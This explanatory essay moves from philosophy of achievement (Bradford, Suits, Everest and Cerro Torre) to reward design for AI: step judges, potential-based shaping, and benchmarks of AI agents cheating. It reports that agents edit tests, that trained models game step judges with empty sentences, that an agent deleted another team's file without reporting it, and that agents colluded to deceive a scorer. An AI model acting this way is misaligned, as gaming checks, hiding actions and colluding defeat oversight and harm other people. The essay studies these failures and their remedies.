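Bradford measures difficulty by effort, but she counts only effort above a certain intensity, because otherwise an undemanding task could become very difficult just by going on for long enough (von Kriegstein 2016, *Review of Gwen Bradford*). Competence means roughly that the person understands how her actions bring about the product. Someone who follows a dowsing rod through a desert and stumbles on buried treasure has worked hard, but on Bradford's view finding it is not an achievement.

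In *The Grasshopper*, Suits (2014) defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer, for example, wants the ball in the hole but accepts rules against carrying it there. In a passage quoted by The Marginalian (2026), Suits says that adding unnecessary obstacles is irrational elsewhere but essential to games. In his account, players must also accept the rules precisely because they make the goal harder to reach. An essay on the book in the New Statesman (2019) gives the example of a mountain climber who would refuse a helicopter ride.

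An objective based on Bradford's account therefore has to track how hard the climb was for this climber and whether her own efforts got her to the top. One based on Suits's definition also has to track why she accepted the difficulty.

### An ascent that was partly flown

Some real ascents are partly climbed and partly flown. In April 2014, an avalanche in the icefall above Everest's base camp killed 16 Nepalese climbers, and the expeditions on that side of the mountain gave up. The Chinese climber Wang Jing took a helicopter over the icefall to Camp 2, climbed from there, and reached the summit on 23 May. The Himalayan Database's *Everest* records for that year list the expedition as a success, with a note that it was helicopter-assisted.

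The flight took Wang from 5,350 to 6,450 metres, nearly a third of the height between base camp and the summit. Elizabeth Hawley, who ran the database, told Nestler (2014) that the database might need a new category for such climbs (*New Everest category “aviation-assisted climb”?*). Wang accepted that the flight could "discount the climbing efforts", but said she had put safety first.

A score based on the height climbed would give her about 69% of full credit. A score based on difficulty might give her more, because she found the upper mountain much harder than on earlier trips. The other expeditions had gone, so she had no footprints to follow.

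Nepal's tourism ministry recognized the ascent, but for a different reason. According to AFP's *China climber's chopper-aided Everest summit recognised*, Wang told officials that she had used the helicopter to drop off equipment, then gone back to base camp and climbed on foot. She later told the Himalayan Database that she had flown to Camp 2 and stayed there. The officials considered how she reached the summit as well as whether she did, but they relied on an account that differed from her later one.

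### A score for difficulty overcome

Suppose a planning program organizes an expedition for a climber called Maya. It can charter flights, hire staff and choose her equipment. A simple utility over histories would be

U(h) = S(h) × D(h)

S(h) is 1 if Maya reaches the summit and 0 otherwise. D(h) is the number of hours of intense effort by which she gets there. Without the words "by which she gets there", the program could have her spend 40 hours on a treadmill at base camp and then fly her to the top.

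Earlier expeditions have left fixed ropes on the usual route, which make it easier. The program considers four plans, with invented numbers.

| History | Summit, S | Hours of intense effort, D | Score, U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya flies to the summit | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Maya climbs the usual route | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| The program has the ropes cut, then Maya climbs | 1 | 60 | 60 |
| Maya climbs the usual route carrying 15 kg of stones | 1 | 55 | 55 |

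The score distinguishes climbing from flying, but both staged histories score higher than the ordinary climb. Maya doesn't know that the program had the ropes cut, and assumes a storm tore them away. She does know about the stones. The program suggested that she carry them, although they serve no purpose, and she agreed.

The program will stage a history even if that makes her more likely to fail. Suppose her chance of reaching the summit is 90% on the usual route, 70% without ropes and 75% with the stones. The expected scores are 0.9 × 40 = 36, 0.7 × 60 = 42 and 0.75 × 55 = 41.25. So the program cuts the ropes, which raises her risk of failure from 10% to 30%.

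A program that maximizes D can also score higher by keeping her unfit, for example by cancelling a year of training that would reduce the intense effort on the usual route to 25 hours. For a related reason, Hirji (2018), in *Not Always Worth the Effort*, objects to measuring achievement by effort. A violinist who practises for months and then plays an extremely difficult piece with ease can be proud of the ease itself. Bradford replies that the performance would be an achievement for most violinists but is not one for him.

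Bradford accepts that washing clothes by hand with a washboard would count as an achievement, but says we usually have more valuable things to do. Her theory therefore does not imply that anyone should live like Maya's program. A person can weigh difficulty against safety, money and other people's needs, but U(h) contains nothing to weigh it against.

Some firefighters have set fires so that they could put them out. If a fire service promoted people for the number of dangerous fires they had fought, an arsonist would do well, and his record would be accurate. The service could remove his incentive by counting undamaged buildings instead, because setting a fire never increases that number. An end-state objective works here because people fight fires to save what is burning. Maya's program cannot use the same remedy, because an objective based only on the end state would again favor flying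 her to the summit by helicopter.

### Three ways to repair the score

The score could leave out any difficulty the program created, count only difficulty that Maya knowingly chose, or cap credit at a fixed limit, here 40 hours.

| History | Original score | Program's obstacles left out | Only difficulty Maya chose | Credit capped at 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flies | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Climbs the usual route | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
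| Climbs after the ropes are cut | 60 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Climbs with stones | 55 | 40 | 55 | 40 |

To leave out the program's obstacles, someone has to know how long the climb would have taken without them. That requires a causal model and a decision about what to compare the actual climb with.

A dispute about Cerro Torre, a rock tower in Patagonia, shows how difficult that decision can be. In 1970 the Italian climber Cesare Maestri used a gas-powered compressor to place about 400 bolts in the rock, according to *Cerro Torre Rebooted* (Cordes, 2012). In January 2012 Hayden Kennedy and Jason Kruk climbed the same ridge without using Maestri's bolts for protection, and removed 120 of them on the way down (*Cerro Torre, an Impossible Mountain*, Alpinist). They created an obstacle if the baseline is the mountain as they found it, but took away an aid and restored the original difficulty if the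 baseline is the mountain before 1970.

Crouch, in *The Compressor Route chopped… more thoughts*, called the bolted route a common possession and said nobody should have removed the bolts without a long public debate and perhaps a vote. Cordes (2012), in *Deviations from Reason*, answered that people who cannot climb a peak without a man-made path have had nothing stolen from them. Kennedy and Kruk removed the bolts after they had reached the summit, so they did not make their own climb any harder. But a program pursuing high scores for later climbers would have the same reason to remove the bolts as to cut Maya's ropes.

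Even with a settled comparison, the program could look for obstacles instead of making them, such as by choosing a week of bad weather or leaving worn ropes unrepaired. Leaving out every obstacle it created would also exclude some real achievements. A program that composes a chess puzzle for a child creates every obstacle in the puzzle, yet the child achieves something by solving it.

### Difficulty that the climber chose

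Requiring Maya's informed choice fits Suits's definition and handles the chess puzzle well, because the child knows what a puzzle is and wants to solve it. It also gives the program no credit for cutting the ropes without Maya's knowledge. But she agreed to the stones, so the program still earns 15 points for them.

Philosophers disagree about whether making a task harder for yourself makes completing it a greater achievement. In *The Competition Account of Achievement-Value*, Dunkle (2019) considers a writer who injects capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies burn, before working on an essay. Bradford's account implies that if he writes just as well, the pain makes his essay a greater achievement. She can reply that the pain will probably make him write less competently, and that other values count against it. Dunkle still finds the implication implausible and measures difficulty by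 the effort an average competitor would need for the same task, so the writer's private handicap adds nothing.

On Dunkle's measure, Maya's stones would add nothing to the score either, and the program would have no reason to keep her unfit. Cutting the ropes would still raise the score, because an average climber would also find the route harder without them. Dunkle accepts that a needless difficulty counts once it is common among competitors, as with the arbitrary rules of baseball. A program that organized every expedition on the mountain could therefore raise the score by making it customary to carry stones.

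Hirji's example of two equally gifted poets, adapted from Virginia Woolf, suggests another distinction, between difficulty that is part of an activity and difficulty external to it. William has an education and time to write, and his struggle is with the poems themselves. His sister Judith writes middling sonnets, and much of her struggle is with household chores and ridicule. Judged by effort alone, hers could be the greater achievement, but Hirji thinks injustice has kept her from the creative achievement she was capable of. Maya's stones also seem external to climbing, while the missing ropes seem to be part of its difficulty because their absence makes the climbing itself harder.

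Requiring a choice also excludes too much. The man with one arm did not choose his difficulty, but tying his shoes is still an achievement. Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, argue that an amateur forced at gunpoint to run a marathon has still achieved something significant by finishing. But they do not think people can earn extra praise by making a task arbitrarily harder, and they note that finding an easier way can also be an achievement.

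The designer could require consent only for obstacles that the program makes. The child would then get credit for the puzzle and the man for his shoelaces, but there would be no credit for the cut ropes. This seems better than using either condition alone, but the program still has a reason to get Maya's consent by any means that works. It could tell her that all great climbers train with stones, or keep suggesting them until she is tired of refusing. The objective could detect this only with information about what she believed, why she agreed and whether she would have agreed if she had been better informed.

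### A limit on the credit

The designer can cap D at 40 without any of this information. The expected scores then become 36 for the usual route, 28 without ropes and 30 with the stones. The program now chooses the usual route, because extra difficulty only makes failure more likely. If success were certain on all three climbs, their scores would tie, and the program would have no reason either to cut the ropes or to leave them alone.

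The cap has to suit both the climber and the mountain. On a hill that takes Maya only 10 hours of intense effort, the program can still gain up to 30 points by adding stones. If she trains until the usual route takes 25 hours, the program can gain up to 15. To lower the cap each time, the designer would need to know how difficult the climb should be for her, which is most of what the objective was supposed to measure.

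A cap also gives no reason to attempt anything exceptional. If Maya wants to try a new ridge that would take 80 hours and has a 50% chance of success, the plan scores 0.5 × 40 = 20, and the program will steer her back to the usual route. That may be acceptable for a program that organizes holidays, but people admire some climbers because they attempted more than anyone required of them.

### A helicopter that nobody uses

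Suppose Maya climbs the usual route while a helicopter waits at base camp, ready to take her to the top if she asks, but she never does. Her effort is the same as before, so U(h) is still 40. A reader commenting on ClimbingNarc's *The Plot Thickens On Cerro Torre* (2012) makes this point about the bolts, which no climber had to use. On Suits's definition, the helicopter even makes it clearer that Maya is playing a game, because she turns down an easier way to reach her goal.

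In an essay on the American Alpine Institute's *The Murder of the Impossible* page, the mountaineer Reinhold Messner complains that the impossible no longer exists, because everyone knows that enough bolts and determination will get a person up anything. Alpinist's *Between Safety and Boldness* dates the essay to 1971, the year after Maestri took his compressor up Cerro Torre. Messner was attacking climbers who relied on equipment, but the loss also affects those who refuse it, because they can no longer set out for a place that nobody knows how to reach.

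A waiting helicopter could also change the climb itself. Maya may find the climb easier because she is less afraid when she knows she can be rescued, or harder because she has to resist calling the helicopter every time she is exhausted. Neither effect seems large enough to make her climb similar to being flown to the summit. The helicopter can take away the achievement of exploring the unknown, but most people who climb Everest today are not doing that anyway.

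The answer affects how a designer should define difficulty. If D measured the effort needed by the easiest available means, it would be 0 for every climber while the helicopter was available. The program could then raise Maya's score from 0 to 40 by wrecking the helicopter. Measuring the difficulty of the route she actually takes removes that incentive.

### Difficulty when nobody needs the result

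Machines that outperform people at a task are a little like the waiting helicopter. Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion at the board game Go, lost 4–1 to the AI program AlphaGo in 2016 and retired in 2019. He said he would not be at the top even if he became number one. He could still play, and beating another person was as hard as before.

Danaher and Nyholm use his case to introduce "achievement gaps". They judge an achievement by the value of what it produces, how the person contributed to producing it, how much her commitment demanded of her and how voluntary it was. Automation can reduce the first three. Someone who walks through a warehouse along a route chosen by an algorithm may work hard, but she has little part in planning the work. In *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, Scripter (2024) distinguishes a weak version of the thesis, that such gaps may appear, from a stronger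 one. The weak version is hard to deny, but it leaves open whether people can find enough achievement elsewhere.

Danaher and Nyholm suggest that factory workers could add their own carvings to machine-made furniture. This could be a real achievement if the workers have creative freedom and buyers value the result. But Danaher and Nyholm warn that employers cannot simply invent tasks to keep people involved. They also suggest hobbies, sport and art outside work, although automation may open similar gaps in achievement there.

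In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers the extreme case, a "post-instrumental" condition in which no practical purpose requires human effort and people can reshape human nature. In a newspaper blog about the book, Smith illustrates the problem by pointing out that nobody would need to go to the gym if a pill gave better results.

Suits is more optimistic and thinks that games belong at the heart of any utopia. Bradford argues similarly. In a thought experiment that Dunkle retells, she imagines that people can get everything they need at the touch of a button and that a pill cures boredom. She expects that they would still find challenges for themselves, as people already do when they bake bread or brew beer although they could buy better. This suggests that difficult activities are worth choosing for their own sake.

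Her prediction may be right about people as they are now. But if people can reshape human nature, they could also remove their desire for challenges, and it is harder to say what they would lose then. Lee's retirement is evidence on the other side, though from only one person. He had been the best at something, and keeping machines out of tournaments can preserve the contest without giving him back that status.

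Artificial obstacles work best where the result itself matters little. A summit has no use, so a climber loses little if she could have flown there. But a medical researcher wants to cure patients, and once a machine has found the cure, she cannot regain the achievement of finding it by solving the problem again without help. If an AI system hid the cure so that she could discover it herself, her achievement would be real, but patients would stay ill while she worked, and the system would be acting much like the firefighter who sets fires.

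## A mathematical solution graded step by step

A patient who needs a cure does not mind whether a person or a machine discovered it, and someone who needs the answer to a calculation may not mind how it was worked out. But a pupil learning arithmetic needs more than the answer. Suppose Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice on each outing. How many masks does he use every two days? One language model correctly found that he uses six a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied six by two to get the correct answer, 12.

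Twelve is the correct answer, and a sound solution would also end with it, so any objective that checks only the answer scores the two solutions the same. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, found the faulty solution in a model that had been rewarded in training only for correct answers.

### Errors that the answer does not reveal

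Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind tested models on GSM8K, a dataset of school word problems. They measured how often a model's final answer was wrong and how often a right answer came with at least one wrong step. For the second figure, people checked the steps of 200 correctly answered problems per model.

The researchers trained one model on outcomes: they had it write 96 solutions to each training problem, trained it on those that reached the right answer, and repeated this several times. They trained another model to imitate complete solutions written by people. In the test, each model wrote 96 solutions per problem and gave the answer it had reached most often.

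A separate reward model can also help choose among the 96 solutions. An outcome reward model learns to predict whether a solution's final answer is right, and a process reward model, or step judge, whether its steps are right.

| What the model learned from | How it chose its answer | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
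| Human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Judged only by their answers, the first two models are about equally good, but faulty reasoning was much more common in the first. These estimates are rough because the people checking the steps often disagreed. The 19.8% figure would be 7.9% if both checkers had to find an error and 31.7% if one was enough. For the model below it, the range is 4.8% to 18.0%.

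The outcome reward model reduced wrong steps surprisingly well, given that it was trained only on final answers. Its scores matched people's judgments of the steps 85% of the time, but matched the correctness of the final answer only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a sound step is easier for such a model than solving the problem. When they trained the first model on these scores instead of directly on right answers, wrong steps fell from 12.4% to 5.5%.

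They warn that this may not happen outside mathematics. A wrong step in mathematics usually leads to a wrong answer, but in other fields bad behaviour can improve the measured result. For instance, an assistant might raise its users' reported satisfaction by manipulating them, and a reward model trained on those reports would then learn to favour manipulation.

### How a step judge learns and scores

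To train their step judge, Uesato and colleagues asked people to mark the first major mistake in each solution. Every step before it counted as correct and everything from there on as incorrect. They had labels for only 1,560 solutions. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to harder problems from a dataset called MATH. Their judge, developed at OpenAI, was a version of GPT-4.

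Their labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, where neutral covered steps that were valid but unhelpful. They mostly looked at solutions that had a wrong answer but that the current judge rated highly, since the judge had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. The judge then learned to predict the labels. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) writes its output for step t as

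p_t = PRM(problem and steps 1 to t − 1, step t)

where PRM stands for the process reward model. An outcome reward model gives one number for the whole solution.

Human labels are expensive, so other researchers generate labels from sampled continuations, a method that *LeanPRM* (2026) traces to Math-Shepherd. A model finishes the solution many times from a given step. If six of eight attempts reach the right answer, the step might get a score of 0.75. This score measures how useful the step is for reaching the answer, not whether the step is sound.

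Lightman and colleagues tested their step judge by having it pick one of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems. It picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of them. They also tested it on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to each. The step judge picked a right answer for 72.9% of these questions, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

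The two reward models were trained on different data, so that comparison is not entirely fair. But step labels also gave better results in a smaller experiment that trained both kinds of model on the same solutions. Uesato and colleagues had found little difference in final answers, which Lightman and colleagues attribute to the earlier study's smaller number of step labels.

Picking a solution requires combining the judge's step scores into a single number. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them, treating the product as the probability that every step is correct. Using the lowest step score instead gave almost the same accuracy, 77.6%. Other researchers use the average or only the last score. The last score makes sense if it already reflects the earlier steps, as it does when the judge estimates the chance of success from the current point.

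These rules differ more when a solution is unusual. The scores below are invented, and each is the judge's estimate of how likely a single step is to be correct.

| Solution | Minimum | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten sound steps, each scoring 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Four steps, one of them wrong: 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.70 |
| The same four steps and six obvious truths scoring 1 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.88 |
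| A single opening sentence with no mathematics, scoring 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The average rewards padding, and the product penalizes long solutions even when they are sound. All three rules score the opening sentence highest because it contains no mistake.

Lightman and colleagues ran into a milder form of this problem early in their project, when they built solutions one step at a time from steps the labellers had accepted. Many solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that "said reasonable things but made frustratingly slow progress". They switched to having the model write whole solutions in advance.

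### Steps as a means to the answer

In most of this research, good steps matter because they lead to right answers. Lightman and colleagues counted their judge's choice as a success whenever the final answer was right, regardless of the steps. The steps are also useful to a pupil, or to a reader who has to decide whether to trust the answer.

A designer who wants step rewards only as guidance can use potential-based shaping. This is the general form of the remedy for the marathon runner's endless bonuses. Each step earns a bonus

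F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the state before the step and s′ the state after it. For a language model, the state is the problem and everything written so far. The potential Φ measures how promising that state is, for example as the estimated chance of reaching the right answer.

Over a solution of T steps, the bonuses add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because every term in between cancels. If the designer sets the potential of every finished solution to 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains. That number depends on the problem and not on how the model solves it. Every policy's total therefore changes by the same amount, and the best policy is still the best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved this result. It holds even if Φ is a very bad guide, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language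 Model Guidance* (2026) points out.

For the same reason, shaping cannot make an objective reward good reasoning for its own sake. Suppose a right answer earns 1, γ is 1, and two solutions of the mask problem both end in 12, one by sound reasoning and the other by faulty reasoning.

| Solution | Potential at the start, after two steps, and at the end | Bonuses | Answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
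| Sound | 0.4, 0.6, 0.9, 0 | +0.2, +0.3, −0.9 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Faulty | 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0 | −0.3, 0, −0.1 | 1 | 0.6 |

The sound solution gets its rewards earlier, which may help a model learn faster and so affect what it has learned when training stops. But no choice of Φ can give the sound solution the higher total.

To make sound steps count in their own right, the designer has to use a different kind of reward. Ng and colleagues also proved that any reward outside this form (apart from rescaling the original one) can change which policy is best in some environments. The designer wants such a change, but it can also make a shortcut the best policy. Suppose each true step earns 0.1 and the right answer earns 1. A correct five-step solution earns 1.5, while thirty true statements that never reach the answer earn 3. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that such repeated bonuses can favour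 longer attempts or delayed finishing.

Practical systems often use the idea of shaping without keeping its guarantee. *TACO* (2026) trains models that use tools, and rewards each tool call according to how much it improves a trial answer. This bonus is a difference in potential, but the training method then rescales the rewards within each group of attempts. *TACO* therefore presents the theorem as support for the design, not as a proof about the trained model.

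### Training a model to please the judge

Lightman and colleagues used their judge only to choose among solutions from a model that they did not train further, so every solution was one the model would sometimes write anyway. Reinforcement learning is a harder test for a judge, because training moves the model towards whatever the judge scores highly, including text unlike anything in the judge's training data.

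Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, ran this test on two freely available families of step judges, Skywork and Qwen. They began with ordinary solutions. Rewording a solution without changing its mathematics lowered its score by an average of only 0.02 with Skywork and 0.01 with Qwen, on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing the numbers in the question, so that the solution no longer fitted, lowered the score by 0.45 and 0.85. But deleting the question lowered it by only 0.20 and 0.07. If a judge scores a solution almost as highly without the question, the score depends little on whether the solution answers it.

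They then trained a small language model (1.5 billion parameters) on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition. The judge's score was the only reward. With the Skywork judge, the mean reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%, or about one of the year's 30 problems.

To find out what the model had learned, Tiwari and colleagues gave it problems from the 2025 competition and reworded its solutions without changing the mathematics.

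| Solutions to the 2025 problems | Mean reward |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, reworded | 0.472 |

Training had raised the reward by 0.395. Rewording removed 0.169 of that, or 43%, so this part of the gain came from style. The other 57% remained after rewording, but it may not reflect better reasoning, since the model still solved almost none of its training problems. Tiwari and colleagues describe its solutions as elaborate but flawed.

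Rewording ordinary solutions had made almost no difference to their scores, so a developer who tested the judge on those would have concluded that style did not matter. Style became important to the scores only after the model had trained on them and learned which phrases raised them. The test on ordinary solutions used a larger Skywork judge than the training run did, which may explain some of the difference.

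The Qwen judge failed differently. It looks for the first wrong step, so Tiwari and colleagues used the minimum of its step scores as the reward. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to 0%. The model being trained had learned to answer every problem with the single sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." Like the opening sentence in the invented table, this sentence contains no mistake because it makes no mathematical claim.

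Such a small model can solve hardly any AIME problems, so it produced very few sound solutions for training to reinforce. With a stronger model or easier problems, honest reasoning might have been the simplest way to score well. The experiment also never rewarded correct answers, which a developer could easily do in mathematics. It therefore shows that both judges allowed shortcuts to a high score and that ordinary training can find them, but not how often larger models would take them.

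Both judges score a text for signs of good reasoning, such as suitable phrases or the absence of errors, rather than observing the reasoning directly. A model can learn to produce those signs without the reasoning that usually accompanies them.

### Step rewards in a supporting role

Several studies from 2026 got better results by giving the outcome priority when it disagreed with the step judge. One common training method has a model make several attempts at each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every attempt is wrong, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing from the reward. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a group of eight will all fail 92% of the time.

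*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses the step judge only for these groups. When a group has both right and wrong attempts, a program that checks the answers sets the reward. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose by about 20% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 12% for one with 7 billion.

Their method also compares each step with the group's average, so a trick that raises every score by the same amount gives no advantage, but one that appears in only some attempts can still be rewarded. The method relies on the step judge for the problems where such judges are weakest. Agrawal and colleagues found that a judge's scores separated right solutions from wrong ones fairly well on an easier benchmark but much less well on harder ones. The gate limits the harm from this, because the judge loses its influence on a problem once the model starts to solve it.

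Another approach adds the two rewards together:

R = λ × process + (1 − λ) × outcome

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, tried this on GSM8K with a model of only half a billion parameters. They calculated the process reward without a learned judge, as the proportion of steps whose calculations matched a reference solution, with a penalty for very long answers. They measured accuracy on 1,319 questions, and on 45 of them they also assessed whether the reasoning as a whole was logically valid.

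| Weight on process, λ | Right answers | Valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.7% | 22% |
| 0.9 | 61.1% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 57.4% | not reported |
| 0.1 | 49.3% | not reported |
| 0 | 53.8% | 40% |

Rewarding only the steps produced the most right answers but the least valid reasoning. The model wrote long solutions that sometimes repeated or contradicted themselves, and a reward for matching calculations does little to discourage this. Giving the answer a weight of 0.1 lowered accuracy by less than three percentage points and was associated with far more valid reasoning. Mixing the two rewards does not always help, though, since the model with λ = 0.1 did worse than the one trained on answers alone.

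The figures for valid reasoning come from only 45 questions. On those questions, the model trained only on steps had a smaller share of matching steps (64%) than the model trained only on answers (77%), which is odd because the first model's training rewarded that share. The differences in validity are large, but they should be tested on more questions.

Designers can also base step rewards on successful runs. In *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents*, Zheng, Mo and colleagues (2026) trained agents to carry out tasks on a phone. A language model extracts milestones from a successful run, such as having pressed the search button, and updates them when the agent finds a better route. In a successful run, only the actions that reach a milestone earn a step reward, so needless taps earn nothing extra. A failed run gets partial credit for the milestones it reached. As training goes on, all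 these rewards are given less weight relative to the outcome.

On the AndroidWorld benchmark, the larger of their two models completed 32.8% of tasks before training. Training raised this to 36.2% with ordinary process rewards, 39.7% with outcome rewards and 44.0% with milestones. Milestones also helped on the hardest tasks, where training on outcomes alone had made the agent worse.

The effect of reducing the weight on step rewards is clearest in Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*. They trained an agent to edit film trailers. One AI model scored each turn, and another helped score the result. The tasks ranged from choosing shots to Fine Cut, a long task in which the agent adds sound and transitions. One version kept the step rewards at a weight of 0.5 through all 50 training updates, while another lowered the weight to zero between updates 20 and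 30.

| Training | Overall score | Fine Cut score | Runs cut off before finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.152 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 0.3% |
| Outcome and steps, fixed weight | 0.334 | 0.239 | 44.1% |
| Outcome and steps, weight falling to zero | 0.447 | 0.293 | 6.2% |

With a fixed weight, the agent looked at more frames and wrote longer reasoning, but it also made about three times as many tool calls as the agent trained on outcomes alone, and often ran out of its allowance before delivering anything. After update 30, the step rewards kept rising while the outcome scores fell. Looking at a shot is good practice, but the agent kept gathering evidence long after it should have started editing.

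Lowering the weight kept much of the early benefit. On Fine Cut, the score was 45.4% higher than with outcome rewards alone. Zhao and colleagues suggest that step rewards help most there because a long run mixes many good and bad turns, and the agent can't tell which were which from a single score at the end. On the three shorter kinds of task, outcome rewards alone did about as well.

Zhao and colleagues chose when to lower the weight after seeing how the fixed-weight run went wrong, which they could do only because they had a separate measure of the result. Their remedy also suits trailers because careful editing is a means to a good trailer. By the end of training, the objective no longer includes the steps. The same schedule applied to Anna's degree would first reward her for studying and then reward only the entry in the register, so bribery would again be the easiest way to get that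 entry.

### Steps that a computer can check

A true theorem with an invalid proof is still unproved, so an objective for proofs has to cover every step. If the proof is in a formal language such as Lean, a program can check each step by applying fixed rules. Soothing phrases don't affect the check, and an opening sentence alone doesn't pass it. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses this kind of checking to reward individual steps.

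*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also distinguishes checking a step from predicting whether it is correct. A learned judge only predicts, so a model can exploit its errors. According to *SHAPE* (2026), researchers increasingly use rule-based step rewards instead of learned judges, because step labels are expensive and learned judges are vulnerable to reward hacking.

Most reasoning is not in a formal language, however. *LeanPRM* uses Lean to label steps and trains a judge on those labels to assess proofs in ordinary language. The Lean labels should be more reliable than labels from another model and cheaper than labels from an expert. But the judge again makes predictions from a text, so a model trained on its scores could learn to use phrases that the judge overrates.

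Even a perfect check of the written steps covers only the text. Uesato and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning need not match the computation that produced its answer. Suppose two models give the same flawless solution to the mask problem, but one reached 12 by those steps and the other memorized the answer and wrote steps to fit it. Every step judge would give them the same score, as would a formal checker.

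The second model's solution is enough if all we want is a correct explanation for a pupil. But to know whether we can trust the model with the next problem, we need to know what it would have written in other circumstances. If Tyrion went out four times a day instead of three, the first model would answer 16, but the second might still answer 12.

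## A program checked by tests its author wrote

A model that had memorized the answer to the mask problem would fail if someone changed the number of outings. Programmers check code in a similar way, by running it on several inputs and comparing the outputs with the right answers. This works well when the code's author is trying to solve the problem, but an author who only wants to pass can do so in other ways, such as by changing the tests.

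AI agents take such options at very different rates. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 as a public record of safety tests, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the highest rate was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The estimates are imprecise. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, for example, cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%.

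The scenarios cover three kinds of cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one run, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. A check that measured only free space would have passed the run.

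Sometimes it is unclear what counts as cheating. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told OpenAI's Astra that the task was to test its ability to play chess. Astra had access to a chess engine on its computer. It used the engine in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and did not mention this in its final output. Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability" as what the model can work out by its own reasoning, and Astra did not use the engine in any of the next five games. Five games is a small sample, but the result suggests that Astra could follow a rule about the process once it was written down.

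### Cheating that takes more than one step

Many cheats consist of a single action. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems on which they could easily cheat by editing the test files or writing the expected answers into the code. A language model judge was very good at recognizing the clear cases. Judges are less reliable when cases are less clear, so *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds into its tasks ways to cheat that a program can detect automatically. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) treats the cheating rates from its automated monitor as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

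Developers can block a cheat once they know about it. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks that offered shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Simple changes to the environment cut the rate of cheating by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of almost 88%. But some models that hardly ever cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. So a model that rarely cheats on tasks it can solve honestly may cheat more when honest work becomes difficult.

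Cheating is harder to notice when it takes several steps that look harmless. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test were supposed to stay isolated from each other, but according to Faisal, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. No single message would have raised an agent's score.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes single-step from multi-step reward hacking. A single-step hack earns a high reward through one undesired action, while a multi-step hack requires at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. The paper's method, developed at Google DeepMind, aims to prevent multi-step hacks even when nobody can detect them.

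### Crediting a step without its consequences

Reinforcement learning usually gives a step credit for everything that follows. It judges the action at step t by the expected value of

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

If an early action makes a large reward possible later, training reinforces that action, whether or not anyone understands why it helped. MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", judges the action by

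rₜ + Aₜ

where Aₜ is the approval, an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person or another AI model. The optimization is short-sighted because later rewards don't count, but the agent can still learn long plans if the overseer sees the point of each step.

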